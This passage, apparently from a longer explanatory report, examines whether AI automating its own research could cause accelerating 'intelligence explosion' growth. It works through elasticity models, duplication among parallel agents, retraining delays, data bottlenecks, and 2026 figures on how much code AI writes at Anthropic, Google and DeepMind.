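Cunningham and colleagues build their growth model around algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computation it takes to train a model to a given standard. It triples when the same result takes a third of the computation. With the same hardware, more efficient algorithms let a company train a more capable model, which then helps the company's researchers find even better algorithms.

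The strength of each link is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Past progress affects the rate of new discoveries both directly and by way of capability, so

total elasticity = direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on discovery).

Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency directly raises the rate of discovery by 0.5%. It also raises capability by 2%, and each 1% gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.35%. The total elasticity of the rate of discovery with respect to efficiency is then 0.5 + 2 × 0.35 = 1.2.

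At an elasticity of exactly 1, doubling the efficiency also doubles the amount of progress per month, so the next doubling takes as long as the last. With a total elasticity of E, each doubling takes 2^(1 − E) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the others take:

| Total elasticity | Length relative to the previous doubling | 2nd doubling | 3rd doubling | 10th doubling | All ten |
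|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 13.8 months | 15.8 months | 41.8 months | 20.2 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

Progress can keep speeding up without growth in outside inputs only if the total elasticity is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues call such progress self-sustaining acceleration. The elasticity condition is stricter than the one for the self-compiling compiler, whose gains grew whenever k was above 1. At k = 1.2, the compiler's speed soon grows by about a fifth on every pass, which is steady exponential growth and corresponds to an elasticity of 1.

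At an elasticity of 1.2, all the doublings after the tenth, however many there are, would take less than two more years in total. Some economists reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for such growth, which becomes infinite by a definite date. No real quantity can become infinite, so the elasticity must eventually fall, and the formula is useful only until then.

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect is well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more researchers. It is also below 1 in studies of software and AI algorithms. Whether AI progress can accelerate by itself therefore depends on how much capable models add.

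### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

To estimate this, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as a product of three numbers that must exceed 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the effort put into improving it. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Tripling the computation behind a model adds about seven points, and tripling algorithmic efficiency is assumed to do the same.

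If those seven points in turn tripled the effective research effort, that would be enough to triple efficiency again. For that to happen, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have met this condition if switching to it had made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. In a survey, the company's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Even if that whole increase came during this period, it is only 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high. At 9% per point, a seven-point gain multiplies research effort by about 1.8, which is less than the required factor of three.

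However, an average would not show a recent rise in the gain per point. If the fourfold gain had come entirely from the last eight points, each would have added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The threshold is also uncertain. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. By the same formula, this would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, and the estimate of 9% would exceed it. But if research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, because companies are giving far more computation to coding agents, the threshold would be higher than 15%. The calibration helps show which measurements matter, but it is weak evidence for whether AI is above or below the threshold.

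*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, which is one part of research effort. A model designs experiments for an AI research task, and a separate coding agent runs them on a single chip. The model's score depends on how much less chip time it needs than the best human expert to get equally good results. Since December 2025, this score has doubled with every 4.6-point rise on Epoch's index, which is about 16% per point. Before then, it rose less than 5% per point.

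This is close to the threshold, but it applies only to experiments. If experiments made up two thirds of research effort, better experimental skill would provide about 10 of the 15 percentage points needed, and faster programming and other work would have to provide the rest. The tasks were also small and had clear scores to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the results of the two models they tested fell by half or more, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

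### Putting repeated work into the model

Nobody has measured how much of AI research repeats earlier work, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that the total elasticity would be 1.2 if no work were repeated and that progress is proportional to the effort spent on new work.

If the company always spends half its effort redoing old work, every doubling takes twice as long as it would with no repeated work. But each doubling still takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, because the elasticity hasn't changed. Even if repeated work always took 90% of the effort, progress would speed up, though every doubling would take ten times as long.

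The outcome is different if the repeated share grows as the algorithms improve. Write A for algorithmic efficiency relative to its starting level, and suppose that the share of effort left for new work is A^(−0.3). This share falls by about 19% with each doubling, from 100% to 81%, then to 66%, and so on. The rate of progress is then proportional to

A^1.2 × A^(−0.3) = A^0.9,

so the elasticity is 0.9 and each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the last.

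| Doubling | No repeated work | Half of all effort | Growing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 24 months | 13.3 months |
| 2nd | 10.4 months | 20.9 months | 14.3 months |
| 3rd | 9.1 months | 18.2 months | 15.3 months |
| 5th | 6.9 months | 13.8 months | 17.6 months |
| 10th | 3.4 months | 6.9 months | 24.8 months |
| All ten | 5.8 years | 11.6 years | 15.4 years |

If the share of repeated work keeps growing, progress never stops, but it no longer accelerates. At first this company is well ahead of the one that always repeats half its work, but the second company catches up after seven doublings and then pulls away. So it is more useful to know whether the share is rising than how much work an AI repeats today.

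*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result about effort that a company diverts from making AI more capable, for example to safety research. Diverting a constant share only delays an explosion, but diverting a share that grows with capability can prevent one. With the paper's illustrative values, diverting 47% of effort at ten times today's capability and 85% at a thousand times would be just enough to turn an explosion into steady exponential growth.

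Checking after each change is the repeated work most likely to take up a growing share of the available effort, but only if the amount of checking grows faster than that effort. Some repeated work, such as redesigning a memory system, could instead make the AI a better researcher, which may raise the elasticity.

It could be hard to tell early on whether self-improvement is speeding up. Li and colleagues calculate how soon an observer could distinguish accelerating progress from steady progress with a 5% chance of error, assuming the observer knows the starting rate and how strong the acceleration would be. If progress comes in steps of 1%, the observer needs 130 steps, which in their example leaves about ten of the 17 months before the explosion. If each step doubles capability, the observer needs nine steps, which leaves less than two of the 19 months. These timelines illustrate the model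 and are not forecasts.

### When many agents have the same idea

Automating research would let a company run a huge number of AI researchers at once, but they may duplicate each other's work. Trammell (2026) compares research with manufacturing in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A company can make twice as many goods by doubling its factories, workers and materials, but if it adds a second research team that writes the same paper as the first, the second copy is worth almost nothing.

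Suppose there are 100 equally promising ideas to test, and each agent picks one at random. Ten agents will test between nine and ten different ideas on average, so they waste about 4% of their effort. A hundred agents will test about 63, and a thousand will test nearly all 100, but 90% of the thousand tests will be duplicates. A shared list would prevent duplication among the first hundred agents, but the other 900 would have nothing new to test. They would help only if someone came up with more ideas or found a way to split the tests into smaller parts.

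Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever makes such a division possible, such as software that coordinates teams of agents or an accurate simulator that lets engineers test many changes at once. The technology available at any given time limits how many researchers can do useful work. His example is a robot factory, which could not double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it hired, because they would need several rounds of designing, building and testing.

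Standard growth models have no such limit. They allow for diminishing returns, but each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. With the limit included, three outcomes are possible once AI does all the research. If the limit rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard models still apply. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole improves, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate, but the acceleration doesn't last.

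New copies of an AI researcher have some advantages over human researchers because they start with the same knowledge and can share code and results immediately, but they also have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that companies will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

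Agent teams already use a lot of computation. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, Claude's research tool uses 3.75 times as many tokens with a team of agents as with one, and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes equations wrote about 13 million tokens each and sent a message roughly once every 48,000 tokens. These totals don't show how much of the work was duplicated, because extra tokens can go to a wider search, to coordination or to repeating the same idea. Sunehag points out that a group can do better than any of its members and still need more total work than a single system with the same resources.

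Trammell proposes an experiment to separate these effects. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of agents one well-defined problem, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, and measure each group's progress in a fixed time. They could then see at what size extra agents mostly duplicate work, and how much that size changes with better coordination.

### Gain, losses, delay and difficulty

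Different kinds of repeated work affect different parts of the feedback loop. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates these parts and combines three of them in a single number:

R = χa/σ.

Here a is the gain in research productivity from a small increase in capability, χ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

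For example, suppose a = 3 and σ = 2. If half the gain is lost because people can't review the AI's work fast enough or the results never reach the next model, R = 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75. Procedures that kept 90% of the gain would raise R to 1.35 without making the model smarter. Burtsev concludes that self-improvement need not switch from fading to growing at any particular level of intelligence.

The delay between an improvement and its effect on research limits how fast improvements can grow, but it doesn't change whether they grow or fade, because it isn't part of R. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months, however many researchers a company adds.

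More computing power or more staff can speed up progress without raising R, so fast progress doesn't prove that AI is driving its own acceleration. R can also rise above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

Repeating a constant share of all work lowers the basic speed of research but does not change R. If copies of a model increasingly duplicate each other's discoveries as the model improves, less of the improvement leads to new discoveries and R falls. If a company has to repeat a long series of checks before using each new model, the delay gets longer.

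Burtsev simulates a set of research methods that can raise capability only to a fixed limit and become less productive as capability approaches it. He places human-level AI halfway to the limit and superintelligence at 80%. He sets the speed so that human-level AI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, and assumes a six-month delay. Half the gain takes effect at the start, and the fraction rises as the AI improves.

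| Gain (a) | Years to human-level AI | Years from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With a gain of 0.5, R never reaches 1, but superintelligence arrives 22 years sooner than without feedback. With a gain of 3, R rises above 1 and falls below it again before human-level AI arrives, because progress has become too hard, but the lead gained in the meantime remains. Burtsev chose these values to show different patterns of growth, and nobody has measured the real ones.

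He also shows that several companies can have an R above 1 together even if none does alone. Suppose each of two companies would have an R of 0.7 by itself, and each benefits from the other's improvements with a strength of 0.5. Together they have an R of 1.2. Secrecy would lower their combined R and lead the companies to repeat more of each other's work.

### Flatline or FOOM

In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky predicted that an AI whose improvements fed back into its ability to improve would either flatline or "go FOOM", his term for an explosion. Steady growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which in the growth model means an elasticity of exactly 1. He thought an explosion was more likely. He argued that technology has advanced faster and faster even though human brains have hardly changed, so an AI that could also improve its own brain should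 advance much faster.

One objection is that negative feedback can keep growth steady without any such coincidence. Suppose the elasticity is 0.8, so that each doubling would take 15% longer than the last if outside effort stayed constant. If outside effort instead grows by 15% in the time of one doubling, the two effects cancel and the doubling time stays the same. If the technology gets ahead of this path, further progress becomes harder and slows down, and if it falls behind, the growing effort lets it catch up. This fits the recent history of AI, in which efficiency and research effort have grown at similar rates.

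But this kind of stability depends on an input that grows at its own pace. If AI does all the research and the hardware is fixed, there is no such input, and Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger. If AI still needs more chips for every advance, the growth in chip production could keep progress steady.

People could also provide negative feedback by slowing AI down whenever it advanced uncomfortably fast and removing obstacles when progress seemed slow. This could keep growth close to exponential. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compare this feedback with the COVID pandemic, when governments imposed restrictions as infections rose and lifted them as infections fell. For it to work, people would have to notice the acceleration and respond within a few doublings.

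Robin Hanson expected more gradual change because he thought progress comes from many small innovations in many places. Companies copy, buy and sell these innovations, so a single AI project would struggle to improve itself faster than the rest of the world improves everything else. He did not rule out much faster growth for the world economy as a whole, so his dispute with Yudkowsky is largely about whether one project would pull ahead of the rest. Burtsev's two companies show how an explosion could happen even if Hanson is right about that.

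The AI researcher François Chollet is more sceptical. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he argued that a mind's achievements depend on its body, tools and culture as well as its brain, so improving the brain alone soon stops helping. He also described science as a system that already improves itself, much as Chiang later described civilization as a whole. Chollet judged that scientific progress had been roughly linear even though the number of scientists had grown exponentially, because each advance made the next one harder and a larger research community spent more of its effort on communication.

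Chollet's observation about science is good evidence that the direct effect of past progress is weak. It is weaker evidence about the effect of capability, because a discovery in physics doesn't produce more physicists, or cleverer ones, within months, while a discovery in AI might do the equivalent. Mathematics was one of his examples of a field that was not speeding up, and it no longer fits. Li and colleagues report that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models. It withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. AI research may not speed up in the same way, because computers can check much of this mathematics quickly, while testing an idea in AI research may take a large experiment.

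### Could better software be enough?

Eth and Davidson consider a software intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over all software research and then improves on a fixed stock of chips. A company that has enough chips to train a leading model can also use them to run a huge number of copies of it. Eth and Davidson expect this number to be many millions within a few years.

Their simplest example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and the total time approaches but never reaches eight months, however many doublings follow. The work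 gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

The AI researchers in this example get cheaper to run, so there are more of them, but they never get smarter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that such savings are essential to sustained growth. Without them, the number of AI researchers stays fixed, and in its model a fixed number can't keep progress growing exponentially, even if they become more capable. This matters for repeated work because redoing old code to make it run faster would help provide the extra researchers.

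To apply the example to real research, Forethought asks how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. An explosion requires an answer above 1. The central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate is 0.8 for chess programs and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson's own best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4. This quantity is the same as the return to research, which Cunningham and colleagues put at about 1, the threshold for an explosion.

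The two analyses are compatible because they cover different situations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI adds while people still do part of the research, and find that it is probably too little for now. Eth and Davidson ask what would happen after AI had taken over all of the research.

All these estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and that growth may have caused some of the progress. Researchers use most of their computing power for experiments, so with a fixed stock of chips, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. For this reason, Eth and Davidson lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2, a range that no longer clearly favours an explosion.

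They also describe several ways around the limit. More efficient software reduces the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. AI researchers could plan experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the answer was clear. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation.

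Small experiments are less useful if the best algorithms work well only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which

capability = T × (the smaller of A and T),

where T is the computing power used for training and A is the quality of the algorithms. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A any further achieves nothing until there is more computing power. But researchers may have developed such algorithms precisely because they expected more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of it, and nobody knows how many there are to find.

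Progress can also stall because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training takes 100 hours, split equally between two steps that must run one after the other. If AI makes one step ten times as fast, training takes 55 hours. Even if that step took no time at all, training would still take 50 hours. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI can't improve hold it back.

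In one test they describe, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements more cheaply than people could, but found hardly any more after a few thousand dollars of computation. People kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. If agents also stall on harder problems, running more of them would mostly produce repeated attempts.

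Progress could still be very fast without an explosion. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which software efficiency doubles 0.7 times for each doubling of total research effort, and the first doubling after full automation takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes about 30 times as efficient in less than a year, even though progress is slowing throughout.

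## How much would retraining each new model slow the process?

In the growth models so far, a software improvement helps with research as soon as someone finds it. That is true of a better scaffold or code that runs an existing model faster. But a better network design or pretraining method helps only once a company has trained a new model with it, and in early 2025 a leading model took about three months to train. If every new model starts from scratch, part of that time goes into relearning what the last model had learned.

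### What a new model has to relearn

A network that starts from scratch has random weights, so it has to learn English grammar, the capital of France and the rules of Python, even though many earlier networks have learned them. The company that trains it repeats much less work, because it still has its code, collected text, training environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring) and findings about which methods work. It also has the old model, which can write training material for the new one. Model-written text already makes up a lot of training data. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, for which a data company generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, largely by rephrasing good documents from the web.

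The share of a training run that repeats old work depends on how much the algorithms have improved since the last run. Suppose a company uses the same chips for the same length of time, and its algorithms have become twice as efficient. The new network reaches the old one's level halfway through the run, so half the run is repeated work. If the company had waited until its algorithms were eight times as efficient, the repeated share would be an eighth. If it retrained after every 10% gain, the share would be 91%. This is only a rough count, because real networks don't learn everything old before they learn anything new. By this count, the repeated share stays constant if the company waits for the same percentage gain each time, and a constant share slows progress without ending its acceleration.

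Relearning any particular thing also takes less time as training improves. By one estimate, a new network in 2026 could be trained to match GPT-2 700 times faster than GPT-2 itself was trained.

### What people have to relearn

For people, catching up takes longer as knowledge grows. Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the “Death of the Renaissance Man”*, starts from the fact that inventors are not born at the frontier of knowledge. They have to learn what is already known, because an education cannot be handed over like a factory. As knowledge accumulates, new inventors must either study for longer or specialise more narrowly, and specialists need larger teams. For example, Ted Hoff had the inspiration for the microprocessor and developed the idea with Stan Mazor, but neither of them really knew how to turn it into a working chip, which Federico Faggin then did.

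Jones found this pattern in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and inventors working alone became less likely to switch fields between patents. The age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade among inventors whose birth dates he could find, though they were not a random sample. His model uses the growing burden to explain why productivity growth did not accelerate in the twentieth century, even though far more people worked in research.

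According to LessWrong's wiki, if human brains never change, a new discovery will eventually require more knowledge than anyone can acquire in a lifetime. That limit seems remote. At the rate Jones measured, the age at first patent would take 150 years to rise by ten years, and specialisation can delay the limit further. But the burden can slow research long before then.

An AI company can copy a trained model, so a million copies need only one training run, whereas a million human researchers must each spend decades learning. If the run takes 100 days, that is about nine seconds of training per copy. The company therefore faces the burden of knowledge once per generation of models rather than once per researcher. But if a new generation arrives every few weeks, even one training run per generation may be a serious delay.

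### How acceleration could survive retraining

Tom Davidson tried to estimate this delay in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025). He began with a standard growth model in which AI does all the research and every improvement takes effect immediately. With his middle estimates, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, though he thought the number of doublings could be as low as two or higher than ten. In the terms used earlier, the middle estimate is a total elasticity of 1.2, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before.

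Davidson then added training as a second step after the research. The overall pace doubles only when both steps take half as long. Five doublings of efficiency halve the research step, and halving the training step takes one more. The company would normally use that doubling to train a better model with the same computation, but it can instead train an equally good model with half the computation, in half the time. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five.

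Suppose the research for a new model takes 12 months and training takes three, so a generation takes 15 months. After five doublings, the research takes six months. The sixth doubling cuts training to a month and a half, so a generation then takes seven and a half months. A company that never shortened its training would do almost as well at first, but each generation would always take at least three months, so its pace could never exceed five times the original.

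With retraining, it takes six doublings of efficiency to double the pace of progress, instead of five. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 0.89 times as long as the last, so progress still accelerates, but from the same starting pace the whole explosion takes about 20% longer. Retraining matters more if the acceleration would otherwise be extreme. If one doubling of efficiency were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the number needed to two, and the explosion would take about 70% longer.

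Treating research and training as separate steps probably overstates the delay, because researchers keep working while a model trains. The assumption that training runs can keep getting shorter is more worrying. The training program has to adjust the weights after each batch of text before starting the next, which limits how much of the work can happen at the same time. Davidson acknowledged that retraining could slow an explosion much more if companies ran into this limit.

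### When the first training run is long

Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model, which gave much longer delays. It begins just after a 100-day training run has produced an AI that can take over all the research. From then on, half the computation goes into finding better algorithms and half into training the AI further. Each day of training adds more as the algorithms improve, but the new training takes a while to exceed the first 100 days. Total training, adjusted for better algorithms, is 1.6 times its starting value after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 and 13 times after 200. In the version without retraining, all the computation goes into finding better algorithms, which take effect immediately.

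The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in the model.

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 100 days | First run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

If the first training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long, and it lasts more than ten months unless the assumptions are very extreme. If the first run takes 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long and usually lasts more than seven months.

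The two methods differ mainly in what they assume about the period before AI takes over the research. The theoretical analysis assumes that training runs get shorter as progress speeds up, so a 100-day run would have shrunk to ten days by the time progress is ten times as fast as today. In the spreadsheet, software progress is about ten times as fast from the start, but the latest run took 100 days. The spreadsheet is the better guide if AI takes over research suddenly, and the theoretical analysis is better if the change is gradual.

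Companies would have a strong reason to shorten their training runs as progress sped up. Suppose a model needs 100 days of training with today's algorithms, and the algorithms become twice as efficient every 30 days. A run that starts today finishes on day 100, but one that starts on day 30 needs only 50 days, so it produces an equally good model on day 80. A company could still be partway through a long run if the speedup came as a surprise.

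Some of the delay in the spreadsheet may also come from how it divides computation, since research with half as much computation would take longer even if training were instant. Davidson called his analysis a rough research note, and some of its figures are inconsistent. The AI improves 100-fold in 200 days in the text but 13-fold in the table. The general pattern is more reliable than any specific number of months.

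One optimistic assumption in the spreadsheet is that the AI never starts from scratch, because each day of training adds to everything it learned before. Researchers have begun to measure whether real networks can keep building on old training this way.

### Building on the old model

The simplest way to avoid starting over is to keep the old weights and continue training on new data. Apart from the risk of forgetting, the main difficulty is that a network gains less from further training the more it has already had. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured this in more than 450 training runs on models with up to a billion weights. They trained each model on D₁ tokens, then either continued with new data or enlarged the model, and trained it on another D₂ tokens. The final loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, followed the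 formula

loss = A × D₁^(−a) × D₂^(−b + c log D₁) + E,

where A, a, b, c and E are positive constants and E is the loss that no amount of training removes. A larger D₁ gives the second stage a better start, but it also brings the exponent of D₂ closer to zero, so each new token helps less. To take made-up values, with an exponent of −0.10, ten times as many new tokens remove 21% of the removable loss. With −0.05, they remove only 11%.

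For a model enlarged from half a billion to a billion weights, the results and fitted curves show that training from scratch eventually does better than building on the old model, even when the comparison leaves out the computation used to train the old model. Liew and Kato could not confirm everything the formula predicts for very long second stages, because random variation hid the differences.

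*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) updated larger models with newer text and tested them on the period after their original data ended, with scores from 0 to 1. A 7-billion-weight model originally trained on about 555 tokens per weight gained 0.09, and a model trained on 2,740 tokens per weight gained 0.05. But an 8-billion-weight model trained on 1,870 tokens per weight gained only 0.02, less than the model trained on 2,740, so these results are weak support for Liew and Kato's result.

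A company can also enlarge the old network and continue training it. Many leading models are mixtures of experts, which contain many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. In *Beyond Sunk Costs*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) took a trained model of this kind with 17 billion weights and doubled its layers by placing a copy of each one right after the original. After more training, they doubled the number of experts, adding a little random noise to the copies so that they could develop differently. The enlarged model had 70 billion weights and averaged 64.2% on a set of tests. A model trained from scratch averaged 58.0%, using as much computation as the enlarged model had used after its first expansion.

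That comparison also leaves out the computation used to train the old model. When Wang and colleagues counted the computation used both before and after enlarging the model in a smaller experiment, enlarging did about as well as training from scratch, or slightly better. It did worse when they enlarged the model very late and had little computation left to train it afterward. They advise using at least roughly as much computation after the expansion as before it. Reuse is therefore most useful to a company that already has a suitable model and would otherwise discard it.

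Planning the expansion from the start works better. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a model that was enlarged four times during pretraining, to a final size of 209 billion weights. In smaller experiments, a model that started with fewer layers and gained more partway through needed about 20% less total computation to reach the same loss as one trained at full size throughout. That would cut a 100-day run to 80 days, a useful saving but much less than the difference between Davidson's 100-day and 30-day cases.

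Published results may understate what the leading companies can do. Shravan (2026), in *Reversible Foundations*, calls growing large models from small ones an "open secret" whose practical details few companies publish. Qwen1.5-MoE, for example, was built from a model with 1.8 billion weights and matched a 7-billion-weight model for about a quarter of the training cost, though some of that saving comes from using a mixture of experts. Shravan grew a model from fewer than 2 billion weights to about 120 billion on a single machine with eight chips. He did not compare it with a model trained from scratch, so his project shows that this can be done but not how much it saves. He also warns that some mistakes in enlarging a model break something the training depends on while the loss still looks plausible, so a company that reuses old weights may have to do more checking.

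Old weights are hard to reuse if the new design is very different. Distillation avoids this problem by training the new model (the student) to match the predictions of the old one (the teacher) as well as the original text, instead of copying the old weights. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that weaker teachers can improve stronger students during pretraining, and that making the teacher stronger sometimes makes the student worse. This matters because a successor will usually be stronger than any available teacher. The new model still needs its own training run, though it may learn more from that run.

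### When people have nothing left to teach

A new model also needs training data that can make it better than the old one. So far, companies have improved their data largely by drawing on people. They filter the web for good writing, pay experts to demonstrate their work, and turn software that people wrote into practice tasks. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that this source runs out once AI is better than the best people. AI must then make its own high-quality data, for example by thinking about a problem for a long time and training its successor on the result. This takes more work than collecting what experts already know.

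New methods would slow the process in a second way, which Forethought calls a paradigm tax. Today's models learned about the transformer, the network design behind most of them, from the original paper and millions of explanations, discussions and programs. A design that an AI invents next year will have none of this material. Adding a few AI-written papers to the training data won't help much, because current models need many varied examples to learn a concept properly. An AI might therefore match human researchers on older methods but fall behind them on its own inventions. It would have to write the equivalent of a whole literature to teach its successor, which would be a new form of the burden of knowledge.

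Forethought expects both problems to slow an explosion but not to stop it from accelerating. Going beyond the best human material makes every step harder by roughly the same proportion, so each doubling can still be shorter than the last. The paradigm tax disappears once AI can learn a new concept from as few examples as a person needs. Forethought would be surprised if the two problems together made an explosion take more than twice as long.

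This judgement depends on the handicap staying about the same. The handicap would grow if better material were harder and harder to check, and that can end the acceleration, as a growing share of repeated work can. When models wrote their own maths questions in experiments, most of the questions were flawed by the fifth round. That is some reason for concern, but those models were small and had no reliable outside check. In programming and mathematics, a computer can often confirm that an answer is right even if no person could have found it, so AI can already produce some material above the human level.

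Others think a lack of data could hold AI back for years. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues that much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. AI research depends on skills such as judging which experiments are worthwhile, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computing clusters. People learn these skills through experience and rarely write them down. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and described what they were doing, gathering enough recordings would take months and the first attempt to use them would fail. He expects delays like these to add several years.

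Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, sees a similar shortage today. Environments that teach a model to resist attacks, for example, need experts in attacking models, and there are few. He expects rushing the work would only fill the training data with poor material. Models can't easily replace the experts, because a model that doesn't understand a messy real-world job can't write realistic examples of it, and it needs such examples to understand the job.

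Forethought argues that AI won't need so many examples for long. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but the same learning method can master both, so an AI could develop a better learning method on digital tasks and then apply it elsewhere. A thousand people recording their work for four months would provide about 300 years of experience in one job. But Forethought is assuming that the software explosion has already happened, and it accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay when AI takes over AI research in the first place.

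Reed's argument is weakest for AI research done on a computer, because AI companies can record their own researchers and test new methods immediately. It is stronger for work such as making chips, where data arrives only as fast as people and machines do the job. If progress came to depend on such data, better software alone could not keep it accelerating.

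## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI researchers do most of their work on computers, so AI companies can record how much of it their models have taken over. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published figures in 2026. Some are counts of the code that AI writes. Others are estimates of the time it saves, the amount of research that gets done, or how fast the models improve. These measures can differ greatly. For example, if writing code takes a fifth of a research team's time, an AI that writes all the code instantly makes the team only 1.25 times as fast.

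### How much of the work AI does

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. At Google, the share of new code generated by AI rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. At Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, AI produced 91.3% of code changes by September 2026.

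The DeepMind figure appears in Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site that also describes how much help the AI needed. Only 11.9% of the changes went through with fewer than three rounds of human instructions. For the other 88.1%, people had to set the direction, correct the AI several times or rewrite important parts. The three-round threshold is crude because it groups changes that took three one-line instructions with changes that people largely rewrote. Still, AI can evidently write nearly all the code while people direct most of the work.

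The amount of code has grown too. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since more code isn't necessarily better code. Some of the code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, so it doesn't save anyone's time. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic would never have assigned anyone to do the work.

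Estimates of time saved rely mostly on people's impressions. Anthropic's figure of a fourfold gain comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, who compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. People can even mistake a slowdown for a speedup. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025, in which experienced programmers working on code they knew well took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. Models have since improved so much that the 19% figure is out of date, but the trial is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

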